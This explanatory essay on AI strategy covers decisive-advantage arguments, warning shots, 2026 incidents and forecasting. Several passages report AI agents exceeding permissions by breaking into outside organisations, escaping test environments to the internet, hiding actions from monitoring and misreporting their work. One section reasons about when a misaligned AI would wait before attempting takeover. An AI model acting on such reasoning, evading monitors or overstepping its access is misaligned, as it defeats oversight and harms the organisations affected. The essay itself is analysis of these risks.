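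If technology advances 10 times as fast, 3 years bring as much progress as 30 years did before. If it advances 100 times as fast, about 0.3 years are enough:

30 ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

Technology companies often have six-month leads. For example, the best closed models are about that far ahead of open-weight models at hacking. But six months would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were 60 times as fast as it was then.

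Kokotajlo also argued that a project could stay ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year. The leading project discovers another 10 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival does the same with 8. The leader can then use 100 new ideas and the rival 98, even though the leader made fewer than a tenth of all the discoveries.

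A modest lead can bring dominance only if the leader can keep its secrets. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and businessmen smuggled out plans and knowledge. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to keep its secrets better because it is much smaller than a national economy. Even with spies in the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo concluded that even a soft takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving one project a decisive strategic advantage.

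### A lead that shrinks as progress speeds up

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose that before AI speeds up research, a project and its rival each produce 10 ideas a year. If the project is 30 ideas ahead, the rival needs three years to make up that gap. Once the rival can produce 100 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years.

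Faster progress also shortens the lead that a project needs. At 10 ideas a year, a decisive lead of 30 years is worth 300 ideas. If 300 ideas remain enough, the two numbers shrink together:

| Ideas per year | Time needed for a decisive lead of 300 ideas | Time that a lead of 30 ideas is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | About 11 days |

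In every row, the leader has a tenth of what it needs. Faster progress alone doesn't bring it closer to dominance. To stay three years ahead while progress becomes ten times as fast, the leader has to increase its lead from 30 ideas to 300. Kokotajlo says this is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

### When secrecy keeps the lead

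The original argument still works if every project keeps all its ideas secret. A rival that started three years later then follows the same path three years behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars joining a motorway. If the second car starts three seconds after the first, it stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows as both accelerate. Once the leader has produced 100 ideas a year for three years, it is 300 ideas ahead.

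In practice, projects also learn from published research, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars forward. In the example with 90 public ideas, the leader gains two more ideas a year than its rival. If it starts 30 ahead, it is 36 ahead after three years. The rival would then need a little over four months to reach the point the leader had reached.

The result changes if one company makes a much larger share of the discoveries. Suppose the leader keeps 30 secret ideas a year and everyone can use another 70. A rival that adds 8 of its own falls behind by 22 a year, so the lead grows from 30 ideas to 96 in three years. That is a lead of about 15 months, but still less than a third of the 300 ideas needed. Kokotajlo thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive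 strategic advantage. In this example, the leader would reach 300 within three years only if its secret ideas also made its own research much faster.

Leading companies keep some of their best models private, but complete secrecy would cost them customer revenue that helps pay for chips. Automated research could make secrecy more valuable, because a company would gain more from each idea it kept to itself.

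Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research. According to him, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government and might instead gain control of it through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, much as the East India Company worked through Bengal's own politics.

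### An army without its supply chain

To illustrate his claim about 30-year leads, Kokotajlo imagined moving all of 1939 Germany back to 1910. He thought it would have about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world.

One reader replied that Germany's tanks would soon run out of fuel. Germany depended on foreign oil, metal and other supplies, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have produced enough of them at the right quality. Before the First World War, an invading army could use much of what it captured, but later armies needed the right ammunition and spare parts. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany could conquer western Europe and use its factories, but then admitted that the reader might be right.

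The same could be true of an AI company. It may have the best software in the world, but it still depends on other firms for chips, electricity and repairs. A government that thought the company was preparing to seize power could order those firms to stop supplying it. An AI system that controlled the factories and power stations would be in a much stronger position, but it would first have to gain control of them.

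In Afghanistan, winning battles didn't give the United States the political result it wanted. In 2001 the United States was far more advanced than the Taliban, whose heavier weapons came mostly from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. American and allied forces quickly drove the Taliban from power, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021.

Nuclear deterrence is a further difference from the early conquests. Atahualpa couldn't destroy Seville in return for the attack on his empire.

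### A lead that grows through the economy

A country might also become dominant if its economy grew much faster than its rivals'. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), studies when this could happen. A decisive economic advantage exists when an early lead in AI keeps widening through its effects on the economy, until no realistic policy would let the other side catch up in time to matter. A country with this advantage can't necessarily conquer anyone, or even force its rival to obey.

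Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which helps developers improve it further. The leader also earns more to spend on hardware. But its lead fades as the follower copies its methods and adopts similar systems.

If hardware is plentiful, the lead keeps growing when this is true:

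learning from use × extra use from better AI > fading of the quality lead × fading of the lead in use

In one of Sytsma's examples, both numbers on the left are 0.9 and both on the right are 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.81 on the left and 0.04 on the right. The left side is larger, so the lead grows even though AI isn't directly speeding up its own improvement. In another example, with weak feedback and fast copying, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

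Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The follower tended to catch up in about 20% to 24% of them. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That requires the leader's economy to gain about 26% on the follower's every year:

1.26²⁰ ≈ 100

About 96% of those extreme results came from runs with an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a lead in AI quality feeds its own growth. The percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. The number that controls the feedback was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. This choice of range gave more than 60% of the runs an intelligence explosion from the start.

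The model is more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then strongly restricted the leader's access to chips, supplies and infrastructure. Among runs that would otherwise have reached the hundredfold gap, the restrictions prevented it in 93% of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. Acting earlier usually worked better. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that the leader can deploy its AI reliably and keep control of it.

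In Sytsma's route to dominance, the leader first becomes enormously richer and may later gain political power. Pizarro took nearly the opposite route, seizing power with almost no resources and becoming rich afterwards. Evidence against one route therefore has little bearing on the other. Even if copying prevents any country from pulling far ahead economically, a small group with better AI could take over a government.

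### How far the analogies go

Barnett accepted that a small group with a slight advantage can sometimes take over a large area, but he rejected the claim that a slight advantage is often enough by itself. The Spanish conquests support him on both points, since the Spaniards won with a small advantage but were also helped by allies, disease and luck.

One real example is enough to show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone it will eventually rule, but we can't estimate how often such attempts work from hand-picked successes. For that, a historian would have to list every comparable expedition before looking at the results, including failures like Narváez's in Florida as well as successes like Cortés's in Mexico.

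Even a reliable success rate would be hard to apply to AI. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each fought in one part of the world while most other powers took no notice. An AI system that tried to take over the whole world would involve every power, though it might persuade some to help. Unlike the conquistadors, it could also copy itself and act in many countries at once. The first difference lowers the chance of success and the second raises it, and the sixteenth-century cases don't show which matters more.

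## Do accidents with early systems change how AGI is pursued?

An accident with an early AI system could give people a chance to learn before they face more capable systems. Japan similarly kept its independence partly because it survived its first encounter with a stronger power and had time to learn from it.

### What an accident could change

Several entries on Kokotajlo's 2020 list concern attitudes toward AGI, including how much attention it gets. Kokotajlo thought that a bad accident or an impressive demonstration could make governments and the public take more notice of AGI. Other problems might then distract them, and they might become disillusioned if AGI took longer to arrive than people expected.

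Large countries might also start enormous projects to build AGI, or people might come to see it as immoral or dangerous, like human cloning. A rush to build AGI would probably bring it sooner, perhaps with a smaller share of the money going to safety. A retreat could have the opposite effects, but it might leave a larger hardware overhang for anyone who later resumed the work.

A government that sees an AI system break into a company may decide either that nobody should build such systems or that it needs one before its rivals do.

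Ideologies can also change quickly. Kokotajlo noted that communism, fascism and other radical movements have spread through whole nations within about a decade. A smaller shift among the people who build or regulate AI could affect which research they allow. For example, if they came to believe that AI systems deserve rights, they might think it cruel to confine a system while testing it.

The entry most directly about accidents is the "warning shot", a convincing case of AI not doing what was intended. It has to be serious enough to change behaviour and small enough to recover from. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that the failure has to be public. Otherwise, only the company that had the accident can learn from it.

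### Will AI fail while people can still recover?

Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (March 2020) set a much higher bar, counting only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI. He doubted that one would happen, because he saw only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to scare anyone and one too capable to fail if it tried to take over. He thought a system within that range would probably wait, realising that an attempt could fail.

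Suppose a system has a 1% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance in a year. It should wait unless it has less than a 2% chance of still being able to try by then, perhaps because its developers plan to replace it:

0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02

Kokotajlo gave about a 5% chance to a failed gamble of this kind.

One reader replied that an AI system can frighten people without trying to take over a country. This reader expected AI employees to embezzle money, assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. Developers would fix these failures one by one until only patient, deceptive systems remained. The value of the early accidents would therefore depend on how far people generalised from them.

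Developers could also mistake a warning for good news. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids actions its operators would notice and dislike. The operators might be pleased that it had learned which actions they consider bad.

### Why people may ignore a warning

Yudkowsky also uses his Covid example to argue that people who worry about AI expect too much from a warning. He thinks they imagine that a frightening event will prove them right and get all their favourite policies discussed. During Covid, he said, politicians never even discussed the measures he thought obvious.

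In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares used gain-of-function research as a test case. This research changes what microbes can do and sometimes makes them more dangerous. Few scientists do the riskiest experiments, often with public money, so he thought a ban should be far easier to agree on than limits on AI, which has huge commercial interests behind it. Yet after a pandemic that killed millions, governments were nowhere near a global ban.

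Covid is an imperfect example because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory, so governments could treat it as a warning about hospitals and vaccines rather than about laboratories. A closer test came in 2014, when the United States had a series of biosafety scares (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). The government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments that year, but lifted the moratorium in December 2017, according to Econlib. Accidents much smaller than Covid therefore led to a pause, though it lasted only about three years.

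Readers of Soares's essay offered other counterexamples, including the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. One reader recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Industry could replace CFCs, and chemical weapons were of little use against a major army. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was harder, but both superpowers wanted this and could put pressure on their allies. AI is harder still to restrict, because many companies and governments want it and the strongest countries are competing to build it.

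Another reader thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind, because a warning could work without any new law if it helped safety researchers persuade an AI company to adopt a particular method.

Even a disaster might not persuade committed sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics how they would react if AI killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They said their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.10% to 0.25%. But people may predict their own reactions badly, and a government could act without convincing the sceptics.

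*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that there may never be a warning that brings an adequate response, so policymakers shouldn't wait for one.

### What Three Mile Island did to reactor building

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, so it fits the definition of a warning shot well.

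American utilities cancelled roughly seven planned reactors a year both before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They cancelled more than 40 between 1973 and the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction had become expensive. The US Energy Information Administration counts another 67 cancellations from 1979 to 1988. The accident may have mattered more than this comparison suggests, since fewer planned reactors were left to cancel. American regulators didn't approve the construction of another reactor until 2012.

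The effect on safety is clearer. Regulators tightened their rules, and before the end of 1979 the nuclear industry had set up an organisation, which still exists, to inspect its own plants. The United States already had a regulator that could refuse to license a reactor, but it had no similar regulator for AI when its AI companies had accidents in 2026.

### The accidents of 2026 and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which wasn't part of the test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

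OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

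OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the kind of technical response that Soares's critic had in mind. But it was the company's own test, and the problem returned in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

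OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total.

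After an outside review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

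In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't good enough at staying within its permissions or telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the accidents hadn't driven investors away.

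### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted that Amodei was right. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the same subject.

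Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay a model on its own, as Meta did, but it may lose customers to rivals that don't.

Amodei called for a slower pace partly because of the accidents, but he also wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He might therefore have made the same call even if no test had gone wrong.

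### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House unveiled an executive order the same day, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

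The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to accidents like the one in July.

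### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

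When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day Trump said they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

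Bessent gave a more specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should take part in "any" military decision made by AI, then referred only to "major" military actions, which could exclude an autonomous drone's attack on a single vehicle. The accidents can't be the only cause of this agreement either, because Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

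### Which responses have lasted

| Response | Who can enforce it | Position in early December 2026 | Causes other than the accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Each company, on itself | Over at OpenAI, though it resumed training without internet access | Few |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A newer version came out about seven weeks later | The model also reported poorly on its own work |
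| Outside evaluators inside companies | Each company, on itself | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Concern about AI that improves itself |
| White House accord | Nobody, by law | First deadlines still ahead | The administration's wish to avoid regulation |
| US-China safety channel and dialogue | Neither side can compel the other | Agreed, with few public details | A wider effort to improve relations |
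| Tighter US controls on AI chips | The US government | In force since November | Rivalry with China |

The chip controls are the only response in the table that legally binds companies, and they are the least connected to the accidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they are meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The controls may slow China's companies, but they don't stop an American company's agents from escaping a test.

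The training pauses have the clearest link to the accidents, since OpenAI stopped work to fix the weaknesses its own agents had exposed. They were also the easiest responses to reverse, because OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to continue, and it did so while a rival was preparing to sell shares. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the owner of the plant's undamaged reactor needed the regulator's permission to restart it, and waited until 1985.

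## How well can anyone forecast what comes first?

Planners need some idea of which AI capabilities will come first and when, so that regulators can be in place before the systems arrive. A regulator that can keep a reactor shut for six years takes a long time to set up.

### Drawing a future at random

Kokotajlo doubted that people can imagine random futures, because they usually start with the part that interests them, such as an AI takeover, and then invent a past to justify it. He and a colleague, Asya Bergal, made the button on his 2020 list to avoid this.

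For each entry, the user enters the probability that it will happen before advanced AI in a way that matters for strategy. The button then includes each entry at random with that probability. If each of the 47 entries had a 30% chance, the average future would contain about 14. Kokotajlo once found the results so crazy that he decided his probabilities were too high.

The main flaw is that the button treats the entries as independent. Suppose prediction tools and persuasion tools each have a 30% chance. The button includes both in 9% of futures:

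0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

But if both depend entirely on whether language models keep improving, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance of getting both is 30%. The error grows with the number of entries. With ten entries at 30% each, the button leaves out all ten about 3% of the time. If all ten depend entirely on the same cause, it should leave them all out 70% of the time. The button therefore produces too few futures in which AI changes almost everything or almost nothing.

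It can also pick two entries that contradict each other. Kokotajlo told users to toss a coin to choose between them and to redraw any future that seemed silly.

A slower version mostly avoids the problem. The user enters probabilities for only the next five years, randomly draws which events happen, then revises the probabilities based on those events before drawing the next five years. A random number determines whether AGI arrives in each year. Events within the same five years are still independent, but events in later periods can depend on earlier ones.

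Kokotajlo wrote a short history from one such run. The draw for 2020 to 2025 included better hardware, prediction tools, automation and a decline in public reasoning. In his story, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021, and about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs by 2025. The next draw included a movement against AI and a chip industry with only three important companies. In the story, AGI arrives in 2029, designed mostly by automated research tools. The company that builds it is four months ahead of its closest rival.

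The random draw determined the events, and Kokotajlo supplied the causes, dates and companies, including details such as Tesla and a four-month lead. The method can stop a writer from choosing only convenient events, but it can't test the story that connects them.

### Asking what each technology needs

Forethought suggests comparing technologies directly on five points: their technical requirements, how much attention and investment they get, how long until they change anything, whether one implies that another already exists, and whether somebody might deliberately speed one up. Persuasion and submarine detection are two technologies that can be compared this way.

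| Factor | Persuasion | Submarine detection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | Arguing well in text, which current models can do | Finding faint signals, plus a huge number of underwater sensors |
| Investment | Advertisers, campaigns and every company that improves a chatbot | A few navies |
| Time until it changes anything | Possibly weeks, through assistants people already use | Probably years, to build the sensors and put them in place |
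| Comparison | Says little about whether submarines are detectable | AI good enough for this would probably come after persuasive chatbots |
| Deliberate effort | Companies could refuse to train models to change opinions | A government could pay for a crash programme |

The first four rows suggest that persuasion comes first. Deliberate effort could narrow the gap or even reverse the order, if companies held persuasion back while a government paid for a crash programme. The order is harder to judge when the factors are more evenly split, as with systems that inspect AI data centres. The technology may be close, but few customers want it and rival governments have to agree on it. Forethought gives no rule for weighing one factor against another.

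The comparison also doesn't measure how much each technology matters. A chatbot's effect on opinions can mostly fade within months, while a reliable way to find submarines could weaken nuclear deterrence. A navy that could find its rival's submarines would keep this secret, so even after both technologies existed, outsiders might be wrong about which came first.

Forethought thinks the order of early changes should affect plans at least as much as the date of AGI does, yet far fewer people study it. It expects AI to change how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like superintelligent agents exists. It is more confident that the order matters than that this forecast is right.

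### Writing the future as a story

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI with a section for each year. He wrote his best guess for 2022, then what he thought would follow from it in 2023, and so on. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used much the same method for *AI 2027*. They wrote the story period by period until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. The final version has one ending in which the race to build AI continues and another in which it slows down.

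A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is also valuable to work through a specific possibility.

Kokotajlo explains why he writes out every step of a forecast in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Doing so can show that an idea that sounded absurd is plausible, or that one that sounded plausible has a gap nobody can fill. It also raises new questions. For example, he began to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings only when his story reached the point where millions of people were asking about them.

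Readers can easily mistake such a story for a prediction that AGI will arrive by the date it gives. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a smaller chance in any other single year, and a 70% chance of arriving after 2027. Then 2027 is the most likely year, even though AGI will probably arrive later.

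The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one actor or many control AI. In "Plateau", companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Investors lose interest, and progress has nearly stopped by late 2026.

"Plateau" correctly has coding agents in routine use by mid-2026, but it was wrong about investment and the pace of progress. Investors were still offering OpenAI money at a valuation above a trillion dollars in November 2026, and progress on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 was fast. This failure doesn't defeat the purpose of the full set of ten endings, which is to let governments test policies against different futures. For the same reason, if one of the endings came true, that would be weak evidence of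 forecasting skill.

### How the 2020 list has done

The entries on Kokotajlo's list had no deadline except the arrival of advanced AI, so an entry that hasn't happened yet isn't wrong. These ten had the following status in early December 2026:

| Entry | Has it happened? | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware improves at least as fast as Moore's law | Yes | Computing per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year | IT之家 |
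| AI understands human language well | Yes | Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code from people's instructions | Anthropic |
| Powerful theorem provers | Yes | A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Williams |
| A large change in investment in AGI | Yes | The idea of AGI guided trillions of dollars | Musser |
| Much better prediction tools | Partly | AI is about level with the best people, at far lower cost | Forecasting Research Institute |
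| Strong persuasion tools | Partly | AI beat champion debaters, but the effect faded | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Espionage gains on counter-espionage | Partly | AI took over a simulated network that had no security team | AISI |
| A warning shot | Partly | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Axios |
| Accurate, very detailed scans of human brains | No | The largest maps cover a fly's brain and a speck of a mouse's | FlyWire and MICrONS |
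| Technology that makes rivals' promises believable | No | AI inspectors for arms agreements are still a proposal | Drexler |

Four of the ten have happened and four have partly happened, but this exaggerates the list's success. Researchers write more about technologies that are arriving, which makes those entries easier to check. Ten entries chosen at random would probably have done worse, since the list also includes a global catastrophe and a single world government.

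Some of the list's wording is also vague enough to fit almost any result. For example, the attack on Hugging Face could count as a hit or a miss, depending on how "warning shot" is defined. It arguably fits the list's description, but nobody has shown that it changed enough minds to meet Kokotajlo's stricter definition from March 2020.

Some successes were also almost guaranteed, because the list includes opposites. To judge Kokotajlo's skill, you would need to know whether events he thought 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. He published probabilities with the button, but told readers not to take them seriously, partly because it was unclear what would count as each event happening.

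### What the 2021 story got right

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 story, then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to earn back their training costs by 2023. He then expected companies to rely less on making models bigger and more on letting them write notes to themselves and work in groups. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026, but with no visible effect on economic growth.

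His biggest miss was on persuasion. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and censorship that would push liberals and conservatives onto separate internets by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he remains very uncertain because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research.

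Forethought's factors would probably have led to the same mistake about propaganda. Judged by nearly all of them, persuasion looks like an early capability, and the technology did arrive early. But as far as anyone can see, governments and parties haven't used it on a large scale.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the story's claims about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
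|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader was impressed and noticed that the technical claims had done better than those about society. But the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and one of the 35 claims was simply that "the hype is building" in 2022.

Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to find a match. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The grader cited as evidence a model that used less than a tenth as many, until a reader suggested Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo also wrote in 2021 about "bureaucracies" of AI models, which readers now take to mean agents that hand work to other agents. That reading is reasonable, but nobody agreed in advance on what would count as a match.

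Kokotajlo's story also has the same selection problem as his conquistadors. Many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and magazines in 2026 interview the ones who were right. His story is still better evidence than a lucky guess about one date, because it got a series of technical steps in roughly the right order.

### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027* has a self-assessment that measures how fast the world is moving through its story. At 75% of the story's pace, for example, something that takes 12 months in the story takes 16 months in reality.

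In February, AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The errors went in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, but OpenAI reached about $20 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was between zero and two months. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects and making computing power a top priority in mid-2026. Its authors think they would have heard if this had happened.

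The overall figure depends on how they combine the results. In February they averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power.

One prediction, about how quickly the length of coding task that AI could complete would grow, received two grades. Actual growth was 104% of the pace in a typical version of the forecasters' model, but 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. To their credit, they reported both numbers, but a less careful group could have reported only the better one.

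Forecasters who give numbers without a story have also made mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But in a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI, but they can't correct this by simply making every predicted date earlier.

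### When automated research and AGI might arrive

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its preferred model for forecasting when one will arrive starts with how much AI already speeds up programmers. It measures the gain as the speed-up minus one, so programmers who work twice as fast have a gain of 1. The simple version of the model assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate.

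In August, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speed-up of 2 times, a gain that doubles every five months, and an automated coder once the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Small changes in the assumptions move the date a lot:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
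| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.5 times | 5 months | October 2028 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest believable value. The group also forecast dates using AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons, and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the assumptions for all three. They admit they may have been biased toward their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before settling his own estimates.

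The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In 2025, their forecasts had moved to later dates.

The forecasts moved again in November, after METR investigated Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would rather have such a system working without humans than the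 world's best human researchers working without AI.

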